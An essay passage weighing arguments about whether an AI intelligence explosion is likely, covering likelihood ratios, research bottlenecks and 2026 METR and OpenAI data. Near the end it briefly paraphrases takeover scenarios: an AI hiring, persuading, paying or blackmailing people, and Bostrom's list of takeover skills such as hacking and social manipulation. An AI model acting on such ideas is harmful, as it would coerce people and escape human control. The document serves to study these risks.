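A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks suggested a parody of Good's argument. Suppose we train a "superteacher," someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion." No known law of nature forbids this, but hardly anyone expects it. A teacher who is 10 percent better than another probably doesn't produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and pupils' brains can only absorb so much. AI may well be different, since engineers can redesign a machine but not a pupil. Believers need facts of this kind about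 AI, in addition to the lack of a known barrier, to show that an intelligence explosion is probable and not just possible.

Critics sometimes say that the reply is an argument from ignorance because it treats our failure to find a barrier as proof that there isn't one. Whether this is a mistake depends on how likely the search was to find a barrier if one existed. A look into a garage is enough to rule out an elephant, but not a flea.

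The DeepMind paper describes a search that could have found a barrier. Sevilla and colleagues asked whether any technical obstacle would prevent a company from training a model in 2030 with 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. They examined the supply of electricity, chips and training data, as well as the delay as signals pass through a large network. They could estimate each of these, and none turned out to be a barrier. This is real evidence, but only for a limited claim about the next few years. Physicists have also searched well for limits on energy and speed, and the limits they found are far above what the brain achieves. But nobody has a theory of what a ceiling on intelligence itself would look like, so our failure to notice one is weak evidence that none exists.

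A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose Ruth gives a 1 percent chance to an intelligence explosion this century, and then learns that researchers have looked for a barrier and found none. If an explosion is coming, they were certain to find none. If it isn't coming, they would still probably find none, say with 80 percent probability, because what prevents it might be cost, lack of interest or an obstacle nobody understands. The ratio is 1/0.8, or 1.25.

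Ruth began with odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 1.25 gives 1.25 to 99, a probability of about 1.2 percent. Suppose she instead sees something twenty times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't, such as several generations of AI in a row that each take half as long to build as the last, with no loss in the size of the gains. Her original odds become 20 to 99, or about 17 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the absence of a known barrier should barely change her estimate, because she would expect to find no barrier in most of the futures where no explosion happens.

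The same test applies to evidence on the other side. *Humanity in the Age of AI* argues that an intelligence explosion has "never been observed in practice" in the sixty years since Good's paper. But Good expected the explosion to follow the first machine that surpassed every human, and nobody has had such a machine. Believers and skeptics both expected those years to pass without an explosion, so the ratio is close to 1.

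The paper's claim that human researchers made every major breakthrough in AI system design from 2023 to 2025 is better evidence, because machines could have made some of them. METR found that AI probably accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, which weakens the point, although speeding up research is different from having the breakthrough ideas.

In the discussion of *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a LessWrong post by lukeprog (2011), a commenter called antigonus distinguished criticisms that aim to show an explosion is unlikely from those that only undermine the arguments for one. The second kind should return us to whatever probability we gave an explosion before we heard those arguments. Similarly, refuting a bad argument for impossibility should return us to our earlier probability, but it doesn't make an explosion probable. If Ruth had dropped from 1 percent to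 zero because of Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem, and then saw that it failed, she should go back to 1 percent.

### Past verdicts of impossibility

Believers often cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford. In a talk on September 11, 1933, he described the huge energy inside atoms but said that anyone who hoped to use it as a source of power was "talking moonshine" (Häggström 2026, *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*). The next day, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and the first reactor ran nine years later.

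Rutherford was probably the world's leading expert on the atomic nucleus, so the story shows that an expert can be badly wrong about what people will be able to do, but not that experts usually are. Suppose experts call a hundred feats impossible and are right about ninety-five of them. Popular histories will mostly cover the other five, because people rarely remember machines that never worked. A reader who knows only those five will think that experts are almost always wrong when they call something impossible.

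Perpetual motion is an example on the other side. In 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines or methods for squaring the circle, which means constructing a square with exactly the area of a given circle using only a ruler and compass. The Academy was right about both, although physicists didn't establish the general law of conservation of energy until the 1840s, and nobody proved that squaring the circle is impossible until 1882. So the barriers existed in 1775 even though nobody had established them, and the skeptics already had good reason for their verdict.

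Rutherford identified no law that atomic power would break. He judged that the methods physicists then had were hopeless, and a new method proved him wrong. Most denials of superintelligence are closer to his than to the modern case against perpetual motion, because no known law supports them. A skeptic could answer that they resemble the Academy's verdict, and that the law will be found later. But the Academy could point to centuries of machines that had all failed completely, whereas AI systems, though they have often disappointed their makers, have steadily taken over tasks that only people could do before.

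Cegłowski's talk offers a better model for a skeptic. In 1945, as physicists prepared to test the first atomic bomb, somebody asked whether it might set fire to the atmosphere. Nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, so the reaction might have sustained itself. The physicists correctly calculated that it would die out. They could rule out a runaway process that nobody had observed because they understood the laws that governed it. To do the same for an intelligence explosion, a skeptic would have to measure how much each improvement in AI helps with the next one, accurately enough to tell whether growth would fade or accelerate.

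A technology can be possible without arriving soon, as weather control shows. One commenter on lukeprog's post mentions a 1966 radio documentary in which experts expected people to control the weather by 2000. Another replies that this would take more power than our civilization generates. If that is right, a practical limit was enough to make the prediction fail, even if no law of nature forbids weather control.

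### Who has the burden of proof

The burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence, and it falls on whoever asks others to change their starting view. Thorstad places it on believers in the singularity hypothesis, because extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior, which is the probability we give it before weighing the specific evidence. Very few things have ever grown as fast for as long as the singularity hypothesis requires. Thorstad adds that believers must give "many excellent reasons" to think such growth will actually happen, and that it isn't enough to show that it is physically possible or that our evidence fails to rule it out.

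Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published a similar argument in 2018. The center objected to Good's word "unquestionably" because machine design might have sharply diminishing returns. Since nobody knows whether it does, the center asked those who predict an explosion to explain why the feedback would be strong enough to cause one.

One answer is that the prior depends on which past cases we compare AI with. The world economy has never grown a thousandfold in a decade, but by Thorstad's own figures, the number of transistors on a chip grew about 33 million times in fifty years. Intelligence might behave like either, or like neither. The choice of comparison can greatly change the conclusion. With a prior of 1 percent, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 leaves Ruth at 17 percent. If she had started at 20 percent, the same evidence would take her to 83 percent.

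In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion under *The basic argument for AI safety*, a skeptic argued that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the chance for any particular decade is far below 1 percent. An opponent replied that it is much more likely to arrive in a decade that follows surprising progress. The skeptic answered that computing had also seemed to be advancing rapidly in 1843, when Ada Lovelace was writing about Charles Babbage's design for a general-purpose computer. It took about another century for anyone to build a working one.

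Another commenter denied that human-level AI is as extraordinary a claim as a supernatural one, or even as a prediction that Scotland will win the next football World Cup. The commenter argued that we know intelligence is possible and that companies are spending vast sums to build it. The commenter suggested a 25 percent chance within a hundred years, while admitting that this might be much too high. Spread evenly, that is 2.5 percent per decade. Dividing by five to be cautious still leaves 0.5 percent for the next decade.

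This is a fair answer to someone who thinks human-level AI is absurd, but not to Thorstad, who grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to the human level. His low prior is for the accelerating growth that would follow, which the commenter's comparison doesn't address. Thorstad can also reply that transistor counts are a poor guide to intelligence, since few people would say computers have become 33 million times more intelligent. His demand for strong evidence seems reasonable when the claim is that an explosion will happen, but is much less reasonable when the claim is only that a superintelligence could exist.

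People who flatly deny that superintelligence can exist also ask others to change their starting view, so they too have a burden of proof. Chalmers asks opponents to identify the obstacle or defeater they have in mind, and asks believers to argue that there won't be any. He only partly succeeded. By his count, seven of the 26 commentaries on his paper were wholeheartedly skeptical, and four of those didn't really engage with his arguments.

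The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, a colleague of Häggström's at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, recently argued that nobody can say what steps a machine would take to build one smarter than us, since anyone who knew would already have done it. She concludes that the idea is "purely speculative" and that we shouldn't worry about it. Häggström replies that the same is true of every technology that doesn't exist yet. By this reasoning, Albert Einstein and Szilard had no rational basis for warning President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons in 1939. Hattiangadi has a point against anyone who confidently predicts superintelligence by 2030, because it is hard to say when something will be invented if nobody knows how to make it. But she treats that ignorance as reassuring, when it should leave us uncertain.

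Finally, we sometimes have to act before anyone has met a burden of proof. If an engineer tells a town that its dam has a 1 percent chance of bursting this year, the town should take precautions without waiting for proof that it will burst. The philosopher Richard Chappell argues along these lines in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*. He holds that there is no barrier in principle to superintelligence and that even a small chance of disaster within a decade justifies precautions. Chalmers drew the more modest conclusion that if there is even a 1 percent chance of an intelligence explosion in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it.

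High stakes don't make an explosion any more probable, and they don't justify every precaution. Suppose a safety program costs $1 billion and would cut the risk of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth. If the risk is 1 percent, the program prevents an expected loss of $10 billion and is well worth the money. If the risk is one in 100,000, it prevents an expected loss of $10 million, far less than it costs. The skeptic in the forum discussion also objected that nobody can do useful safety research on a technology that doesn't exist. If that were true, the program wouldn't reduce the risk at all and would waste money even if the risk were 1 percent.

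## The case that an explosion is possible but unlikely or slow

In addition to his low prior, Thorstad argues that research slows as it goes on, for reasons that would hold back machines as well as people. This argument is about growth rates, so it leaves superintelligence possible, and data could refute it. There was little data on AI research itself until the autumn of 2026, when outsiders got figures from inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Skeptics and believers have been arguing over those figures since.

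### Fishing in a pond that nobody restocks

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish in the shallows are caught first and those that remain swim deeper and take longer to catch. In the 1950s, drug companies won American approval for more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, but by the 2000s the figure was less than one. Developed countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. The productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by putting far more people and money into research.

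Thorstad accepts that AI would remove one cause of the decline, the growing amount that each new researcher has to learn. But he thinks the main cause is that the easier problems get solved first, no matter who works on them.

Hardly anyone denies that ideas get harder to find, and some models that predict an explosion already include this. The dispute is about whether they get harder to find faster than the supply of researchers grows. The chip figures help Thorstad less here than they seem to. Moore's law implies about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. If the research behind each doubling grew eighteen-fold over that period, each doubling took about 15 percent more research than the one before. Better chips didn't create more engineers, so the industry had to hire them. But if AI systems did the research, doubling chip performance could let a company run twice as many of them, when the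 next doubling would need only about 15 percent more.

Thorstad could reply that chip research also needs factories, which nobody can copy like a program, and that research productivity may fall faster in the future. He concedes that falling productivity may not matter much for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. But his claim concerns improvement by many orders of magnitude, and we can't infer from forty years of chip research how hard the last of them will be to achieve.

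### The slowest tenth

If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad takes this point from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 90 thinking and programming and 10 waiting for a model to train. AI that does the thinking and programming ten times as fast would shorten the project to 19 days, saving 81. Making that AI another ten times faster would shorten the project to about 11 days, saving only 8 more.

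The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the training run stays at 10 days. Faster thinkers might find a way to learn the same thing from a run of one day. Thorstad doubts that they could shorten every slow step at once, since better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a good argument against an explosion that takes a weekend, but a weaker one if the explosion takes five years.

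Anthropic, for example, reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Writing code is only part of a researcher's job, so research did not necessarily go eight times faster. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, applied several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had made each researcher more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

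Experiments may be the hardest bottleneck to remove. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models a researcher who repeatedly chooses an idea and tests it. A perfect researcher always picks the best available idea, while an ordinary one picks it one time in ten and otherwise chooses at random. The perfect researcher is at most ten times as fast, however many bad ideas there are, because the ordinary one still picks the best idea a tenth of the time. In Luuk's simulations, a perfect researcher needed 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, and 9.4 when each took one.

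The cap follows from Luuk's assumption that intelligence affects only the choice of experiments, but a clever researcher can also invent faster ones. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital work, which covers most AI research, although a training run that lasts for months is still a slow experiment.

### Felten's logarithmic model

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to rise much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially over the years, while performance improved roughly in a straight line.

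The computer scientist Ed Felten had already built a model on this pattern in the Princeton CITP post that put the burden of proof on believers. Suppose that designing machines is like playing chess, so that multiplying a machine's intelligence by some factor only adds a fixed amount to its performance as a designer. If I is intelligence and c is a constant, then

dI/dt = c log I

and intelligence after time T grows roughly like T log T, barely faster than a straight line.

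This feedback is weak. Suppose I starts at 2, logarithms are to base 2, and c is 1 per year. Intelligence at first rises by 1 point a year. By the time it reaches 1,024, it is rising by 10 points a year, so the machine is 512 times as intelligent as at the start but only ten times as good at designing its successor. The first doubling takes 16 months, and the doubling from 512 to 1,024 takes about 54 years.

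Felten said that nobody can know whether machine design works like this, but he found it very plausible. However, steady gains in Elo points are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites believers in an explosion to name another measure that rises exponentially. The length of the tasks that models can complete is one, at least for software.

### Turing and the Library of Congress

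Thorstad also thinks the leading arguments for an explosion fail on their own terms. Chalmers supports his thesis about proportionate gains in design ability with one example. He says Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when good ideas were still easy to find, so it can't show that returns will stay high after many rounds of improvement. The example also fails to separate intelligence from design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they couldn't have designed a computer. And the example would support the thesis in the form Chalmers needs only if the machines Turing designed were good designers themselves, when it isn't obvious that they could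 design anything.

These objections leave Chalmers's thesis with little support, but they don't show that an explosion is unlikely. Ord's theorem shows that growth can speed up even when each round adds less than the last, if the rounds get shorter quickly enough.

Bostrom's argument uses a simple formula:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving AI. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit of improvement. If effort grows tenfold while recalcitrance doubles, AI improves five times as fast. Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. For instance, engineers who had made the first working copy of a human brain could simplify it to run faster, and a program that had learned from a small collection of text could then learn from the whole Library of Congress.

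Thorstad finds both examples plausible but thinks Bostrom reads too much into them. New technologies usually improve quickly at first. Bostrom concedes that improvements to brain copies might soon bring diminishing returns, and a program that has learned from the Library of Congress can't repeat the gain by reading it again. An explosion would need a long series of such gains, and these examples show only the first few.

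### More researchers, the same chips

Suppose a company replaces its researchers with a hundred times as many AI systems but gets no more chips for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) use what economists call the elasticity of substitution, or σ, to work out how much more research the company does. If σ is above 1, the extra researchers can largely make up for the shortage of experiments, perhaps by designing smaller and more careful ones. If σ is below 1, they mostly end up waiting for chips.

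Using the formula in their paper, and assuming that researchers and chips count equally, a hundredfold increase in researchers has these effects:

| σ | Increase in effective research |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2 | 30 times |

At 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers would only double the research.

The condition for an explosion also depends on σ. In the growth equation, λ measures how well researchers work in parallel and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If σ is above 1, growth on a fixed stock of chips accelerates whenever λ is greater than β. If σ is exactly 1 and the inputs count equally, growth accelerates only if half of λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, the first condition holds and the second fails. If σ is below 1, growth accelerates only if β is negative, which means that ideas would have to get easier to find. Whitfill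 and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

They estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, well inside the range where an explosion is possible.

But bigger models need bigger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu tried a second version that counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. The cost of these experiments has risen faster than wages. In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

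So the same data imply either that chips are hardly a bottleneck or that they are a complete one, depending on the estimate. Neither estimate is strong evidence. There are only 27 observations, and the companies don't publish how much computing they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what the companies used for training, because that was OpenAI's reported ratio in 2024. They point out that this is especially damaging to the second estimate, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The first estimate has better data, but it leaves out the growth in the size of models, which clearly affects how much computing an experiment takes.

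### The dispute in 2026

In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. As an illustration simpler than his model, suppose an improvement worth 100 points makes AI better at research, which leads to a second improvement. The process sustains itself if the second improvement is also worth 100 points, and accelerates if it is worth more. On Naam's estimate, the second would be worth 10 to 20 points and the third 1 to 4, and all the improvements after the first would add a total of 11 to 25 points before the process died out.

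Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, lists Naam's main reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion. AI could automate only short pieces of AI research, each gain in ability should produce a smaller speed-up than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and he admits that he may be underestimating it, as other forecasters have.

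The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion in November. According to Smith, they found that progress had accelerated, but that each unit of it took more resources than the last. They fitted an economic model of self-improvement to the data and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but, for the same reason as with chips, doesn't rule it out. To rule it out, they would need to show that ideas are getting harder to find faster than AI can add researchers.

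GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, also from September, takes the other side. Its many authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They point out that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI. Automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more, and better AI would then increase that number again. They think preliminary evidence suggests this could overcome diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks, and compress years of progress into months. Naam doubts that adding so many AI workers would speed up progress that much, and argued in a follow-up post that large teams of AI agents are less effective than many people believe.

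According to GovAI's summary, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI was completing 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. The share has grown quickly but is still low. If AI did that 26 percent instantly and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up would have to come from AI helping people with the other 74 percent.

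### Whether AI research can be checked like mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. He argues that AI went from poor to superhuman in mathematics within a few years because developers could check its answers automatically, and that AI research has the same advantage. His main example is pretraining loss. A language model first learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text kept out of its training data. A researcher, human or machine, can try a change and see whether the loss goes down.

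Cindy Wu objected in a reply to Patel on X that choosing the right measure is most of the work. A system that optimizes for a bad measure will find ways to score well without becoming more intelligent. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that improvements found with one measure tend to help with others. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating images. He also suggests measures that are hard to fake, such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained on nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity.

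For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models by pairing each year's published methods with each year's public data, from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Patel says that most of the data gains came from better filtering of text and from generating new text, which ordinary AI researchers can do without experts in other fields. If so, automated AI researchers could do this work too. However, the experiment was small, and the largest companies may get their gains in other ways.

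The comparison with mathematics has two weaknesses. First, checking a proof usually takes little computing power, but checking an idea about large models can require a large training run, so the shortage of chips remains a constraint. Second, in the essay that started the exchange, Patel wrote that AI is good at "unlocking a ton of low-hanging fruit." If research is like fishing in Thorstad's pond, we should expect those early gains, followed by a slowdown. Patel has a good case that AI will soon make discoveries very quickly, but his argument also requires that there are many discoveries left within reach.

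### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR had better access than any of these writers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data. Their published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

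That interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. If the first explanation is right, part of the apparent acceleration is measurement error.

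METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI itself now accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the reasons. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life." According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic also redacted that analysis, the part most relevant to Thorstad's argument.

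Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of progress implies a much larger speed-up for researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from more computing as well as better methods. If each used to contribute half, and only the methods sped up, they would have to advance three times as fast to double the total. Better methods require labor and experiments. If these matter equally and the experiments don't increase, tripling the output takes nine times the labor. Cotra estimates that researchers have sped up by a factor of 4 to 9, then raises this to perhaps 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

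Cotra infers that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a skeptic can argue from the same estimate that if ten times the labor only doubled the pace, returns are diminishing sharply, as Thorstad said they would. The next doubling might take another tenfold increase or more. How serious an obstacle that is depends on how fast AI labor grows, and so far it has grown very fast.

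Anthropic's acceleration may also have a cause other than AI agents. The blogger nostalgebraist, in a recent addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's models accelerated similarly in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. The usual explanation is that OpenAI had begun using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train its models to reason at length. Each company has sped up once, by a factor of about two, so perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit a year later.

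dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a sudden jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits the data quite well. That is still an acceleration, but a smaller one. With only a handful of models on the graph, it is hard to tell these stories apart. METR may have good reasons to prefer its own, but readers can't check them.

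### The claim that nobody has observed self-improvement

METR's findings also bear on the claim in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that nobody has observed the process Good described. Mohamed El Louadi, who finished the paper at the end of November 2025, meant sustained, open-ended and autonomous improvement. His claim is still true because people still direct the research at Anthropic, but it doesn't cover the weaker kind of self-improvement that METR studied, in which people take part.

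Two of El Louadi's graphs also prove less than he claims. One shows annual gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But no model can score more than 100 percent on MMLU, so gains had to shrink as models approached that limit. The other graph shows loss falling smoothly, with no sign of acceleration. But El Louadi calculated that curve from the growth of computing and a standard formula that makes it smooth, rather than plotting measured losses, so it could not have shown an acceleration even if there had been one.

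### OpenAI's tasks and losses

Both sides also cite OpenAI. According to GovAI, the company reported in September 2026 that its systems routinely complete research and development tasks that would take its staff days. Smith cites the commentator Theo Jaffee, who takes OpenAI's data as evidence that AI can't yet fully automate even the smaller research tasks. Both claims can be true if the systems succeed at some long tasks and fail at some short ones, which is the kind of unevenness that creates bottlenecks.

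In November OpenAI released the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on part of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. Naam hadn't seen this kind of evidence when he wrote, two months earlier, that there was no sign of acceleration.

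The break in the loss trend may not be a sign of self-improvement, however. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of computing to spare. The OpenAI executive Greg Brockman described the model released around the time of the break in much the same way. On this account, the loss is falling faster because OpenAI is catching up, and it should go back to falling slowly once the backlog of research is used up.

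A faster fall in loss has also not produced an equally sudden rise in ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indexes of ability show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers published a hypothesis on December 5 to explain this. They suggest that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which the loss doesn't measure.

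Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss is measured before reinforcement learning begins, so it misses everything the model learns afterwards. This is a problem for Patel's view that loss is the clearest measure of progress in pretraining. The divergence also fits Thorstad's position, since a sevenfold change in one of the underlying quantities has so far made no visible difference to how fast ability grows, though believers can answer that the break is less than a year old.

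### What would prove each side wrong

A doubling of the pace of research fits both views, because a feedback loop can be strong enough to speed research up once but too weak to keep accelerating it. The test is whether research keeps accelerating as AI takes over more of the work. The thresholds in this table are rough, but they show which way each figure would have to move to favor either view.

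| Figure | Latest value | Bad for skeptics | Bad for believers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace, compared with the period before October 2025 | 1.9 | It reaches 4 and keeps rising, with no faster growth in computing | It stays near 2 while AI does most of the research, or better data bring it down to 1.1 |
| Yearly fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss | 0.156 | The fall continues or steepens for years, and indexes of ability speed up too | It returns to about 0.022 |
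| Strength of the loop, by Naam's estimate | A tenth to a fifth of the self-sustaining level | It passes that level | It stays far below that level when AI does nearly all the research |
| Cost of each unit of progress | Rising, according to Garicano and Imas | It falls for several years in a row | It rises faster than AI labor gets cheaper |
| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 2.58 or −0.10 | Good data put it above 1, with λ greater than β | Good data put it below 1 |

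The last row applies only to an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is below 1, AI could still improve as fast as companies can build data centers. That would be slower than an explosion on existing chips and much easier for outsiders to see.

Some of these figures already exist but are not public. METR saw estimates of Anthropic's algorithmic progress, along with details of its bottlenecks and forecasts, but could not publish any of them. A separate document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. People with access to the same data could not agree on how far the process had gone, so outsiders, who have seen much less, have good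 reason to be unsure.

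## Arguments about the people instead of the claim

Outsiders who can't see the AI companies' data often judge the people involved instead. Some critics of superintelligence and some believers in it reject the other side's views because of who holds them. Most of these remarks are irrelevant to whether a superintelligence can exist, but a few are relevant to how far to trust somebody's word, which matters when the evidence is secret.

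### Five ways to dismiss superintelligence

One way to dismiss superintelligence without addressing the claim is to call it science fiction. Newport, a computer scientist whose September 2026 post calls superintelligence a fairy tale, describes recursive self-improvement as "a rhetorical crutch that lets you somberly discuss sci-fi scenarios." But an idea's appearance in novels is almost no evidence about whether engineers can make it work. People went to the Moon a century after Jules Verne published a novel about the voyage in 1865, while nobody has built the time machine H. G. Wells wrote about in 1895.

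Another argument of this kind is that belief in superintelligence is, as Cegłowski put it in a 2016 talk on Idle Words, "a form of religion." Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeats his point that believers hope for immortality and a God they build themselves. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) replies that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick. To tell them apart, we have to look at their arguments and results.

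A third charge is that superintelligence is marketing. James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema (2025), argues that warnings of catastrophe justify enormous company valuations and make the people who issue them look indispensable. "And that is really what all this is about," he writes, "profit." Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich donors and their "propaganda money." O'Sullivan thinks companies spread the idea to escape regulation, while Sacks thinks donors spread it to bring regulation about. Both may be partly right about the money, but neither account is evidence of what machines can do. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the donors' movement, told Roytburg that a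 risk doesn't become less serious when some wealthy people take it seriously.

O'Sullivan also argues that superintelligence is a distraction: "While we fixate on hypothetical machine gods, actual AI systems reshape human life." His examples include software that dictates warehouse workers' movements and moderators who watch violent videos for low pay. These harms are real, but a claim can distract from them and still be true. News that a comet will hit a city in thirty years would distract the council from fixing potholes, but that would not be evidence against the impact.

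Whether the debate draws attention away from present harms is a separate question. O'Sullivan points out that a US executive order mentioned civil rights and labor but placed its strongest duties on developers of the largest models. MIRI expects attention to one danger to spread to related ones, but neither source measured the effect.

The last charge is that the believers are strange. "They're far too weird for us to expect them to ever act reasonably," Newport writes of the staff at AI companies. Cegłowski complained of "AI cosplay," in which believers imitate the machine they imagine. Bostrom had listed six skills that an AI would need to take over the world, including hacking and social manipulation, and Cegłowski thought some people in Silicon Valley were using the list as a guide to their own behavior. Such behavior would be a good reason not to trust these people with power, as Newport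 concludes, but not a good reason to think they can't build a superintelligence.

### Better arguments from the same critics

All of these critics also argue about the claim itself. MIRI counts 22 arguments in Cegłowski's talk, and half of them concern what a superintelligence could do or whether anyone could build one. One is that Stephen Hawking was far more intelligent than a cat but could not have made one get into a carrier, so a superintelligence might find people just as hard to control. MIRI answers that a machine with an internet connection could hire someone to catch the cat. People are also easier to influence than cats, because a machine can persuade, pay or blackmail them by text.

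Cegłowski also points out that children need years of experience before they become intelligent, and asks why an AI would be quicker. MIRI replies that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years has 100,000 appointments, while Britain's National Health Service, by MIRI's estimate, has that many contacts with patients in 3.6 hours. A year of its records would therefore contain nearly 50,000 years of one doctor's experience. This is a good answer where records exist, but there are none for a treatment that nobody has tried.

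Newport argues that AI companies avoid explaining how to build a superintelligence by saying their models will work it out. In an earlier post, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he wrote that he would worry about Tyrannosaurus paddocks once somebody convinced him that we were close to cloning dinosaurs. As evidence that we weren't close to superintelligence, he said the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond simple demonstrations. That evidence is now out of date, since AI helps Anthropic's engineers produce several times as much code as before. But it's still reasonable to ask forecasters which steps they expect and why.

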